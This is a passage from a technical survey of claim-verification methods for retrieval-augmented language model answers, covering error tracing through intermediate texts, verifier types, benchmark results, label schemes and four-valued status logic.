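With correct labels, giving the model only the sentences that annotators had matched to each claim, instead of all the evidence, raised macro-F1 by four points. When a model predicted the labels, the gap grew to about 16 points. Matched sentences gave 59.6%, while repeating all the evidence gave 43.4%, well below the 56.4% for rumours left unsplit. The tests with predicted labels covered only part of the dataset and varied from run to run, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. When some labels are wrong, short, relevant passages seem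 to help the model recover in a way that the full evidence does not.

A second labelling model produced almost the same pattern, with 58.4% and 44.2%. It marked 35% of claims "unverified", compared with 16% for the first model. This kept some wrong labels out of the final verdict, but the second model found only 4% of the false claims.

### Tracing a claim through intermediate texts

Many systems answer from notes the model has written. To summarise a long book, a model may summarise short sections and then combine the summaries until one remains. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions about large document collections, extracts people, places and relationships from the text, writes reports on groups of them and answers from the reports. Each step can introduce an error that the next step treats as source material. A checker that compares the answer only with the last set of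 notes may therefore find support for a claim that the original documents contradict.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) works backwards from the answer. Claimify splits the answer into claims. For each claim, a language model reads the texts that went directly into the answer and selects the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. It returns the numbers of those sentences and a summary of them. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a sentence, though its summary could still be wrong. The model then decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, using the summary if the sentences came from an intermediate text and the full passage if they came from an original document.

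If the evidence supports the claim, VeriTrail repeats the check on the inputs to the texts that supplied the evidence, and continues back to the original documents. If it doesn't, VeriTrail checks the inputs to all the texts just read, in case the model missed something, and stops after a set number of consecutive failures. When an intermediate text supports a claim but its inputs don't, the model probably introduced the error when writing that text.

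In an example about car sales in China from Microsoft's *VeriTrail* blog post, the final answer included the claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow sales. The closest intermediate text had the weaker wording "may also contribute". Neither that text nor its inputs fully supported the claim, so VeriTrail located the error in the final answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from GraphRAG answers about 1,479 news articles. The VeriTrail and embedding-search results below use GPT-4o.

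| Method | Macro-F1, books | Unsupported claims caught, books | Macro-F1, news | Unsupported claims caught, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 74.0% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures | 84.5% | 70.8% | 79.5% | 55.9% |
| Embedding search, then a verdict | 69.6% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 57.5% |
| All the source text given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1% | 31.2% | 49.8% | 70.1% |

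In VeriTrail, stopping after one failure caught far more unsupported claims than the setting with the best macro-F1, but only 44% of the claims flagged this way in the book summaries, and 55% in the news answers, were unsupported. VeriTrail gives the same verdict to contradicted claims and to claims that the sources don't address, so a contradiction checker would need another step to separate them.

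Much of the improvement came from having a model read the candidate sentences. Replacing that step with embedding search, on about a third of the data, lowered the best macro-F1 from 69.2% to 61.5% for books and from 81.2% to 77.7% for news. But having a model read the sentences is expensive. With GPT-4o and three failures allowed, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per claim for books and $2.12 for news, not far below the cost of human annotators. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and one failure allowed, it cost 9 to 14 cents per claim.

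VeriTrail traced only 32% of the errors it located in book summaries to the final step, and only 22% of those in news answers. If those diagnoses are right, most of the errors were already in the model's notes, and checking the answer against its immediate inputs would have missed them.

### Checking for missing contrary evidence

One way to test a search is to plant contradictions in the collection. The tester takes claims that the collection supports, adds copies of the supporting passages with one detail changed, and counts how often the altered copies reach the verifier. The original passages should stay in the collection because they push contradictions down the results. Changed numbers, names and negations need separate counts, since a search can do well on one and badly on another.

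If a search returns only passages that agree with a claim, searching again without the detail in question can help. The query "Aldwick Maritime Museum adult weekday price" contains no figure, so it shouldn't favour a page that says £9 over one that says £12. Merging near-identical pages also helps, because ten copies of one press release can fill the list of results. The search for contradictions can go deeper than the search for support, as it does in the GE HealthCare system.

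The verifier should receive each passage with its heading and date. VeriTrail once rejected a correct claim because the model selected a line about falling Nike sales in a region but left out the heading "North America" several lines above. A missing heading could also hide a contradiction.

When the checker finds nothing against a claim, its report should include the name of the collection, the date of the search, and the number of passages the verifier read. A person can read the full documents for a small sample of these claims and count the contradictions the search missed.

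## Grading how far the evidence supports a claim

After the search returns passages, a verifier grades how far they support the claim. The three main kinds of verifier differ widely in cost, and one has no direct way to report a contradiction.

### Three kinds of verifier

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts labelled "entails", "contradicts" or "neither". Given a passage and a claim, it returns a probability for each label, with no explanation. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) took a classifier already trained on about 885,000 pairs and adapted it to scientific claims.

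Small fact-checking models such as MiniCheck also take a document and a claim as input, but they output only whether the document supports the claim. Like other two-label checks, they don't separate contradictions from other unsupported claims. A builder can work around this by also checking whether the document supports the opposite claim, such as "The museum does not open on Sundays". This is harder for "Adults pay £9 on weekdays", whose opposite has to cover every other price. Developers often train these small models on examples written by a larger one. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on text from a 405-billion-parameter model.

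The third kind is a large general model prompted as a judge. The builder provides instructions, label definitions, the passage and the claim, and the model returns a label and, if asked, a reason. Changing the labels only takes a new prompt. However, the judge may not supply a probability. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) requested one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the provider's interface rejected the request. A builder can instead ask the same question several times and use the share of each answer as a rough score.

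In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which share features with all three kinds. A decision model takes a claim, some evidence and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer but no text. The list could include "contradicts", but Do Rosario and Atef used only "supported" and "not supported".

### Accuracy and cost on a shared benchmark

The benchmark behind that leaderboard, also called LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets of claims that people have checked against documents. Each claim is labeled either supported or unsupported, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a verifier distinguishes claims that a document contradicts from claims it doesn't address. A system's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets, and random guessing would score 50%.

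On 15 November 2026, the five best single models on the leaderboard were all decision models, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report these figures in *GauntletScore*, which describes a system their company sells. GauntletScore queries two decision models, adds a large general model unless both confidently find the claim supported, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. It scored 79.5%, the same as the best single model.

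Progress since 2025 looks modest. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) compared older verifiers on five of the datasets. AlignScore, a verifier in the entailment tradition, averaged 71.8%, GPT-4o 72.6% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 76.1%. The top decision model of November 2026, nimble-v4-max, averages 77.8% on the same five. Results also vary a lot between datasets. The leading models score about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a model's reasoning, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which tests answers to experts' questions.

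Similar overall scores can hide very different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with its three component models on 2,992 claims:

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 78.7% | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Decision model B | 77.8% | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Large general model | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

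The large model caught about 12 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than either decision model, but rejected many more sound ones. GauntletScore's lead of 0.4 points over the large model could be due to chance.

Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. A decision model called Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, which is too close to show which is better. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. That difference matters more than their similar scores if the checker is meant to stop unsupported claims.

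The prices were much further apart. A thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. If the verifier compares every claim with every passage, an answer with 30 claims and 20 passages needs 600 comparisons, which at those prices would cost about 3 cents with Jev and $5.36 with GPT-6 Astra.

Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a combination in which GPT-6 Astra checked only the claims on which Jev's confidence was low. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy for $2.92 per thousand claims but still accepted 19% of the unsupported ones. Sending GPT-6 Astra the same share of claims at random was about as accurate, so Jev's confidence was not much help in choosing which claims to send.

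### From passage scores to claim scores

For each claim and passage, an entailment classifier returns three scores: *e* for "entails", *r* for "contradicts" and *n* for "neither". They are probabilities, so *e* + *r* + *n* = 1. The checker then has to combine the scores from all the passages. Koomullil uses the highest values:

support score = max(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, …, *e*<sub>k</sub>)

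refutation score = max(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *r*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *k* is the number of passages. Take the claim "The Aldwick Maritime Museum opens on Sundays", with three passages and invented scores:

| Passage | Entails | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's notice, which says it opens from Tuesday to Sunday | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A news item, which says it is shut on Sundays this winter | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
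| A review of its model ships | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The support score is 0.96 and the refutation score is 0.90. They add up to more than 1 because they come from different passages, and together they show that the evidence conflicts. Averaging the scores across passages would hide the conflict. The average of the "entails" column is 0.33, and it would fall to about 0.11 if the search returned seven more reviews that don't mention opening days.

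A single mistake can change the result when we take the highest value. Suppose a verifier wrongly sees a contradiction in 1% of passages, and its mistakes are independent. With 50 passages, the chance of at least one false contradiction is almost 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Searching more passages for contrary evidence therefore requires a more accurate verifier or a second check of each apparent contradiction.

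The scores also shouldn't be read as frequencies. Among the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, human annotators had marked 29% as supported.

### Claims that need two passages

Some contradictions appear only when the verifier reads two passages together. Suppose an answer says, "Visitors can take the lift to the lighthouse gallery." One page on the museum's website says that the gallery is on the second floor, and another says that the lift serves only the ground and first floors. Neither page contradicts the claim by itself, so a verifier that reads them separately should give each a low refutation score. Taking the highest of these scores still gives a low result, so the verifier misses the contradiction.

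Joining the two pages into one text solves this problem but creates others. The verifier then returns one set of three scores that add up to 1, so "entails" and "contradicts" can't both be above 0.5. If the notice and the news item about Sundays were joined, the verifier would have to favour one or split its probability between them, and the result would look like uncertainty instead of conflict. A joined text also doesn't show which passage led to the verdict, and the relevant line may be harder to find. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) mentions that GPT-4o seemed to judge better when it read one passage at a time, but gives no figures.

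A checker can score the passages separately first, then combine a few related ones for any claim that has neither clear support nor a clear contradiction. Trying every pair would take a lot of computation, since 20 passages form 190 pairs.

HalluTree, a system by Oomen and colleagues, takes a similar approach. GPT-4o first sorts claims into those that a passage can settle directly and those that need reasoning. Two small verifiers check the first group. For the second, GPT-4o lists the relevant facts, writes numbered steps from them to a conclusion, and checks each step. HalluTree averaged 74.6% on the five datasets. Treating every claim as direct lowered the average to 67.2%, and treating every claim as needing reasoning lowered it to 72.6%. The two routes use different models, which may explain some of the gap. The listed facts can also include elementary knowledge from outside the evidence,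 which a strict grounding check would have to exclude.

### SciHal's three labels and eight labels

Three labels don't show what kind of mistake a claim contains. SciHal, a 2025 competition run by the publisher Elsevier, tested a scheme with three labels and a finer one with eight. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*) took questions from users of a research assistant, split the assistant's answers into claims, and had a language model plant errors in 65% of them. Subject experts then labelled 4,592 claims against the abstracts of the papers behind each answer.

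A second expert relabelled the claims on which the first expert and a language model had disagreed, about half of the total. The table gives the two experts' agreement on these harder claims as an F1 score, which would be 1 if they applied a given label to exactly the same claims.

| Label | Broader label | What is wrong with the claim | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Nothing | 0.62 |
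| Numeric error | Contradiction | A number differs from the source | 0.50 |
| Opposite meaning | Contradiction | It negates the source or uses an antonym | 0.40 |
| Related but unverifiable | Unverifiable | The source covers the topic but not this point | 0.31 |
| Misinterpretation | Contradiction | It overstates, understates or draws a faulty conclusion | 0.27 |
| Entity error | Contradiction | A name differs from the source | 0.26 |
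| Unrelated and unverifiable | Unverifiable | The source is about something else | 0.14 |
| Missing information | Contradiction | It omits a condition, which changes the meaning | 0.04 |

The experts agreed most on numbers and reversals, where the conflict is explicit in the text. They almost never agreed on missing information. One expert gave this label to 105 claims, but the other gave it to only four of those and marked 37 of them as entailed. Even with three labels, one expert chose "entailment" and the other "contradiction" for about 20% of the harder claims.

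Some of the definitions are open to disagreement. The example of an entity error is a claim that attributes a rain forecast to The Weather Channel when the source attributes it to the BBC. Both could have forecast rain, so the claim contradicts the source only if the reader assumes that there was one forecaster. The case of Shakira's nationality in FEVER depends on a similar assumption.

The competition's test set came from the same pool of harder claims. The best systems had an average F1, weighted by how common each label is, of 0.62 with three labels and 0.47 with eight. Those scores are low, but the experts agreed on only 55% of the harder claims with three labels and 44% with eight.

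Schopf and colleagues, who won the three-label task, combined three entailment classifiers fine-tuned on SciHal's examples. On the half of the test data used for the public ranking, the combination scored 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 for GPT-4o, both prompted as judges. Part of this advantage probably came from learning the annotators' habits. Schopf and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical cases in which annotators had labeled a detail missing from the source "contradiction" in one and "unverifiable" in the other. The prompted models followed the written definitions and usually labeled such cases "unverifiable". They also tended to use that label when the source supported a claim only by implication. Low scores on SciHal may therefore partly reflect inconsistent labels.

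### Partial support: overstated points and added points

Many sentences are partly right. A 2026 study of clinical answers, *Verifiable by Construction* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), has a separate label for them. The researchers gave 14 language models 222 invented clinical questions, along with sections from four medical guidelines, and told the models to attach a short word-for-word quote to every claim. A judge, deepseek-v4-flash, then read the question, the claim and its quotes, and chose one of four verdicts:

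- **Fully supported:** the quotes support every point in the claim.
- **Partially supported:** the quotes address at least one point but don't support all of them.
- **Not supported:** the quotes address none of the points.
- **Contradicted:** the quotes state the opposite of at least one point.

"Contradicted" overrides the other verdicts. Consider the sentence "The museum closes on Mondays and charges children under twelve £5." The museum's notice supports the first half and contradicts the second, so this scheme labels the whole sentence contradicted. Thakur and colleagues' scheme has only full, partial and no support. It would call the sentence partially supported and give it half a mark, the same mark it would give if the notice didn't mention the price.

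Most of the models could quote accurately, but their quotes often failed to cover the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. gpt-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Longer sentences were fully supported less often because they contain more points to support, but length explained only part of the difference between models.

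Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond the quote cited to support it. An overstated claim makes the quote's point too strongly. It may turn "is reasonable" into "should", extend advice for one group of patients to everyone, or turn an association into a cause. An added point is missing from the quote. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote supported the dose and the purpose but did not give a starting date.

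Across all 14 models, 3,145 claims with exact quotes were neither fully supported nor contradicted. The judge classed 87% of them as containing an added point and 13% as overstated. Claims with both faults counted as overstated, so at least 87% contained an added point.

The two faults need different remedies. An added point may have support elsewhere, so the checker should search again. When the judge searched the guideline sections that the models had read, it found the missing support for 94% of the partially supported claims with an added point. A program confirmed that this text was in the guidelines, but only the judge decided whether it was sufficient. Among claims with exact quotes, changing the prompt to ask for quotes that support every point also raised the share of fully supported claims by an average of 11 percentage points.

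An overstated claim usually needs rewording rather than more searching, because the relevant passage has already been found and supports only a weaker claim. Splitting the answer into smaller claims doesn't help much either. It can turn the starting date for aspirin into a separate claim that the quote doesn't support, but it can't separate "should" from the advice it strengthens.

Studies also label overstatement differently. The claim "Children enter free" leaves out the museum's age limit. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules it would be partially supported, because it widens the group. Under SciHal's rules it would probably be a contradiction, because it omits a condition. Contradiction rates from the two schemes therefore can't be compared directly.

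In the clinical study, the main judge found only two contradictions among 7,049 claims with exact quotes, while two other models acting as judges found six and eleven. These counts are weak evidence of how often the answers contradicted the guidelines, because each answering model had chosen its own quotes and the judges did not look for passages that contradicted the claims.

A support score alone can't represent partial support. A score of 0.5 might mean that the passage covers half of the claim, or it might reflect the verifier's uncertainty about whether the passage covers the claim at all. A checker that must distinguish these cases should split the claim further or request a separate label.

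### How often graders agree on partial support

Agreement depends heavily on the task. For the 2024 Text REtrieval Conference, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on sentences from 45 sets of answers. Each grader read a sentence and the first passage it cited. When the humans worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 pairs:

| Grader | Full support | Partial support | No support |
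|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 18% |

GPT-4o assigned "partial support" much more often than the human assessors did, and "no support" about half as often. On other questions, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may come from assessors accepting the suggested label.

The human labels were also an unreliable standard. In a follow-up study of the disagreements, another person regraded 537 pairs. This person's agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance level) was 0.27 with GPT-4o and only 0.07 with the original assessors.

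Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement. Two people graded 70 claims from the clinical study and reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other, and 0.86 and 0.81 with the judge. Both agreed with the judge on all 30 claims it had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partially supported, the first grader considered four fully supported and the second five, so the judge was slightly too strict. The quotes were short and the judge's rules were detailed, which probably made the task easier. Both graders also co-wrote the study.

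Changing the judge can still change the results a lot. The quotes from Gemini 3.8 Flash fully supported 74% of its claims, according to deepseek-v4-flash, but 68% according to gpt-5-mini and 54% according to grok-4.3. A published support rate means little without the judge's name and the definition of "partial".

### Typical verifier errors

Verifiers can wrongly accept a claim because it resembles the evidence, or wrongly reject one because it differs from the evidence in a harmless way. The examples below use the invented museum.

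| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The evidence says £9 and the claim says £12, but the verifier accepts it | The verdict stays the same when the figure changes |
| Dates | The verifier rejects this year's price because last year's list gives another | The contradicting passage describes a different period |
| Negation | The verifier accepts "The museum does not close on Mondays" because most of the words match | A claim and its opposite both get high support scores |
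| Scope | The verifier accepts "Children enter free" without the age limit | Adding "all" or removing a condition doesn't lower the support score |
| Swapped roles | The museum lent a ship's bell to a school, but the claim says the school lent it to the museum | Exchanging the two names doesn't change the verdict |
| Excessive strictness | The verifier finds no support for "A nine-year-old enters free" | It rejects fair paraphrases and simple inferences |
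| Outside knowledge | The verifier accepts a true claim that the passages don't mention | The verdict stays the same when the passages are removed |

Small errors are easy to miss in long texts. One of the LLM-AggreFact datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of its claims are unsupported. One of GauntletScore's decision models caught 21 of them when it checked each summary as a whole. GauntletScore, which also checks the parts separately, caught 33. The errors that it caught and the single model missed were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer not named in the article. Hobbs and Hinson used AI agents to classify these errors, and no person checked the results.

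GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Where this rule decided the verdict, it rejected 29 unsupported claims but also 107 supported ones. Numbers can differ for harmless reasons, such as rounding or a change of units, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason to check the claim again than as proof of a contradiction.

GauntletScore is also strict enough to reject many supported claims. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of its decision models accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with one trivial detail missing from the source.

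Reliance on outside knowledge is harder to notice because the verdict often matches the facts. A large model may mark the ungrounded claim about Canberra as supported because it learned the answer in training. Relying on outside knowledge can also hide a contradiction if the evidence is newer than the model's training or describes a private matter, such as one patient's dose. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, a 2026 study, examines this problem by removing evidence in several rounds. It notes that most fact-checking studies prompt general models without training them to keep their verdicts consistent with the evidence.

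## Giving each claim a status

Once a claim has a support score and a refutation score, Koomullil sets a threshold for each. A support score at or above its threshold counts as evidence for the claim, and a refutation score at or above its threshold counts as evidence against it. The claim then has one of four statuses:

| | Refutation score below its threshold | Refutation score at or above its threshold |
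|---|---|---|
| **Support score at or above its threshold** | Supported | Contested |
| **Support score below its threshold** | Unknown | Contradicted |

Koomullil's worked example uses a made-up clinical answer, with thresholds of 0.70 for support and 0.50 for refutation. The claim that an allergy check found the patient safe scores 0.45 for support and 0.71 for refutation, so it counts as contradicted. A claim about the follow-up schedule scores 0.30 for support and 0.20 for refutation, so it counts as unknown. Setting the refutation threshold lower than the support threshold makes sense when missing a contradiction is worse than raising a false alarm.

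Now take the claim "Visitors can bring dogs into the Aldwick Maritime Museum". According to the museum's website, dogs on leads are welcome, and a verifier gives this page a support score of 0.82. In a review, one visitor complains that staff made her leave her terrier outside the model-ship room, and the verifier gives the review a refutation score of 0.55. With a support threshold of 0.70 and a refutation threshold of 0.50, the claim is contested. Raising the refutation threshold to 0.60 makes it supported. Raising the support threshold to 0.85 instead makes it contradicted, and raising both makes it unknown.

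The same evidence can produce a different status under different thresholds, so a status means little without them. The rule also never compares the support and refutation scores, so it can mark a claim "contradicted" even when the support score is higher. A checker should therefore store both scores with the status and send claims near a threshold to a second verifier or a person.

### Belnap's four values

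The four statuses come from a logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap published in 1977 for computers that reason from incomplete or inconsistent information. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so two disagreeing sources would make a whole collection useless for reasoning. Belnap's logic avoids this by allowing a statement to be true, false, both or neither. "Both" means that the computer has information for and against the statement, not that the world itself is contradictory.

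*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning program that uses a related logic. Run on 940 statements about medicines, the program found information both for and against 92 of them, including an inference that opioids are not addictive. These conflicts did not spread to the other statements.

*Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics* (2023) represents each of Belnap's values as a pair of digits. If the first digit records evidence for a claim and the second records evidence against it, then supported is (1, 0), contradicted is (0, 1), contested is (1, 1) and unknown is (0, 0). *4DL* (2022), another paper on four-valued logic, describes two ways of ordering the values, by the quantity of information and by its quality, meaning how far it points towards truth:

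| Ordering | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of information | Unknown | Supported, contradicted | Contested |
| Truth | Contradicted | Unknown, contested | Supported |

The ordering by information describes how a claim's status can change as a search continues. When the checker scores each passage separately and keeps the highest scores, a new passage can raise a score but can't lower one. A claim can move from unknown to supported, or from supported to contested, but never back. More searching therefore can't settle a contested claim. Someone has to discard or discount a passage, for instance because it is out of date.

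The ordering by truth determines the status of a sentence that combines claims. The sentence "A and B" has support only if both parts do, but evidence against either part counts against the whole. Joining a supported claim to an unknown one therefore gives an unknown sentence. Joining a contested claim to an unknown one gives a contradicted sentence, because there is evidence against one part and no support for the other.

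Negating a claim swaps the two digits, so the negation of a contested claim is also contested. Unequal thresholds break this rule. "Visitors can't bring dogs into the museum" should score 0.55 for support and 0.82 for refutation, the reverse of the original claim. With thresholds of 0.70 for support and 0.50 for refutation, the original is contested but its negation is contradicted. A builder who doesn't want the status to depend on how a point is phrased needs to use equal thresholds or check both phrasings.

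For inference, the logic groups "both" with "true" because the statement has at least some evidence for it. A checker should instead withhold an answer when a claim is contested, as Koomullil does, which is safer for a reader who would otherwise see only the favourable evidence.

### Why joint scoring hides disagreement

In Koomullil's main experiment, the verifier read all the passages as one text, so each claim had a single set of scores for "entails" (*e*), "contradicts" (*r*) and "neither" (*n*), which add up to 1. Both thresholds were 0.5.

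Joint scoring makes *e*, *r* and *n* sum to 1, and *n* can't be negative, so *e* + *r* is at most 1. A contested claim needs *e* ≥ 0.5 and *r* ≥ 0.5, which is possible only when both are exactly 0.5 and *n* is 0. With the thresholds from the clinical example, no claim can be contested, because 0.70 + 0.50 is more than 1. Joint scoring can produce "contested" only if the two thresholds add up to 1 or less.

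The cost appears when sources disagree. Scored separately, the museum's notice and the news item about Sunday closures make "The museum opens on Sundays" a contested claim. If the verifier reads them together, any of these invented results is plausible:

| Entails | Contradicts | Neither | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Supported | The reader gets no warning about the closures |
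| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Contradicted | The checker rejects a claim that the official notice supports |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Unknown | The checker searches for more evidence when it already has evidence on both sides |

Koomullil joined the passages because many of the answers combined facts from several passages, and scoring them separately led the checker to block many more sound answers. Lowering both thresholds to 0.4 would make "contested" possible again, but it would also apply that status to claims where the verifier could not clearly classify a single passage. A better repair is to score the passages both together and separately, and keep the higher result for each score.

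### Judging support and refutation separately

Another way to remove the limit is to ask the verifier two questions. Allen and colleagues asked a language model whether it could verify a statement and, in a separate prompt, whether it could refute it. The first reply had to end in "verified" or "cannot verify", and the second in "refuted" or "cannot refute". Neither reply restricts the other, so the model can answer both "verified" and "refuted" for the same statement.

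Allen and colleagues tested this on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half right and half wrong. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, and counted a verdict only when the model verified without refuting or refuted without verifying. On average, the two-question method raised macro-F1 by about six points over asking once whether the answer was true, but it gave a verdict on only about 54% of the items, compared with all of them for the single question. It could skip the hard items, so the gain doesn't show that it judges any given item better. It also took roughly twice as much computation.

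About 30% of the results were "both". These were mostly factual questions with one correct answer, and the models answered from memory without reading any sources, so the conflict came from the models themselves. The rate also varied by model family. In one of the two sets, OpenAI's models both verified and refuted 59% of the items, and Anthropic's did so for about 20%.

The same fault could make a checker report a disagreement that isn't in its sources. To guard against this, the checker can require a quotation for each side before it marks a claim as contested. Quotations from two different passages suggest a real conflict, but if both come from the same sentence, the verifier has probably contradicted itself.

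### What to do with a contested claim

A contested status can have several causes, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The passages describe different times | Last year's price list says £8 and this year's says £9 | Use the passage that matches the date in the claim |
| The passages describe different conditions | The museum charges £9 on weekdays and £12 at weekends | Put the missing condition back into the claim |
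| One source is more reliable | The museum welcomes dogs, but a reviewer reports having to leave one outside | Give the museum's page more weight and mention the review |
| The sources really disagree | Two historians date a ship's bell to different decades | Tell the reader about both dates |

Koomullil mentions an example from American law in which "contested" is the right outcome. Federal appeals courts in different regions sometimes reach opposite rulings on the same legal question. An answer that states one ruling as settled law is contested, and further checking won't change that. If the answer is rewritten to say that the courts disagree, the two rulings together support it.

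Taking the highest score ignores who wrote each passage, so one angry review can count as much as an official notice. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, reserve "contradicted" for claims that conflict with reliable evidence. Each link in their knowledge graph can have a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1, and relying on the link adds a penalty proportional to −log *w*. The penalty for a link with a weight of 0.5 is more than six times that for a link with a weight of 0.9. This reduces the influence of weak sources, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and a poor choice could suppress the influence of the only source that is right.

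Contested claims are worth separating from contradicted ones, even if both can block an answer. Koomullil's suggested limits for legal research, which are illustrative, allow contested claims to make up 8% of an answer by weight but contradicted claims only 2%. The gap is reasonable because a lawyer can use a point that courts dispute as long as the answer identifies the dispute.

### When the evidence cannot settle a claim

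Other classifications leave out "contested" or divide "unknown" more finely. Saeed and Razniewski labeled claims in LLMpedia's machine-written articles as supported, refuted or insufficient, which allows two measures of accuracy. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of all gpt-5-mini's claims. This figure shows how much of an article Wikipedia can confirm. Of the claims it either supported or refuted, Wikipedia supported about 98% (68.4 ÷ 69.6), which shows how rarely it contradicts the model.

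Three labels work well when the evidence is a single reference article. But when Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against other websites, their program joined text from up to three pages before the judge labeled the claim, and none of the labels could record a disagreement between pages.

Li and Song use four statuses: supported, contradicted, unsupported and out of schema. The last is for claims that a knowledge graph can't express. For example, a graph that stores only a museum's opening days, prices and exhibits can't represent "The guides are patient with children". Searching the graph again won't help with that claim, whereas an unsupported claim about prices might only need a better search. The scheme has no status for conflicting evidence, so a claim with reliable evidence on both sides fits the definitions of both "supported" and "contradicted".

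They also prove that no rule can sort unsupported claims perfectly using the graph alone. If nobody has recorded whether a museum has a café, the graph is the same whether it has one or not. A rule that looks only at the graph must therefore treat the claim "The museum has a café" the same way in either case, so it will either reject the claim when it is true or accept it when it is false. How much a missing fact should count depends on how complete the evidence is. A name's absence from a full staff list is a good reason to doubt that the person works there, but its absence from a news story is not.

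*Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem for evidence from sensors and other measurements. It calls a claim admissible if the measuring process could, in principle, establish it. Formally, whenever two states of the world would produce the same distribution of measurements, the claim must have the same value in both. A counter on the museum's door can establish that 200 people entered on Saturday, but not that 50 of them were children, because 50 children and 150 adults produce the same count as 150 children and 50 adults.

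Their system marks each claim as certified, rejected or unresolved. A certified claim is admissible and has enough support from the measurements. A rejected claim is one that the measurements could never establish, and everything else is unresolved. "Rejected" is an unfortunate label, since the claim about the 50 children could be true and ticket records might prove it. A checker that showed its labels to readers would need a different word.

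In a controlled experiment, removing parts of the sensor data cut the number of admissible claims from 12 to 6 and then to 3, and restoring the data brought all 12 back. The idea is harder to apply to messier material. In a test where the system had to propose its own claims about a scene, it linked only 17% of them to exactly the right objects.

Koomullil's scheme would normally mark all these unsettled claims as unknown. A builder can keep the four statuses and add a reason to each "unknown": the search found nothing, the evidence can't represent the claim, or the measurements can't distinguish the claim from the alternatives. Only the first is a reason to search the same evidence again.

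### Where the claim came from

Some schemes record a claim's origin, which is a different matter from how the evidence bears on it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a proposal for systems that retrieve facts from knowledge graphs, use three statuses:

- **Base:** an accepted source directly supports the claim.
- **Derived:** the claim follows from base claims by stated rules, and a program can check the derivation.
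- **Hypothesis:** a language model or another statistical method proposed the claim.

For instance, a catalogue may say that a ship's bell is in the lighthouse gallery, and a floor plan may say that the gallery is in the museum. Both are base claims. The rule that an object in a room is also in the building makes "The bell is in the museum" a derived claim. If a model guesses that the bell came from a particular ship, that is a hypothesis, and it remains one, however high its confidence score, unless an accepted source or a valid derivation supports it.

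This rule keeps guesses out of a database of accepted facts, but it doesn't catch contradictions. The rules for deriving claims contain no negation, so they can't establish that a claim is false. A guess that the bell is in another town's museum stays a hypothesis, just like a guess nobody has checked. If two accepted sources disagree, both statements can be base claims. Wang and Wu prove that everything certified is true if the sources are correct and the rules are valid, but if two base claims conflict, at least one source is wrong.

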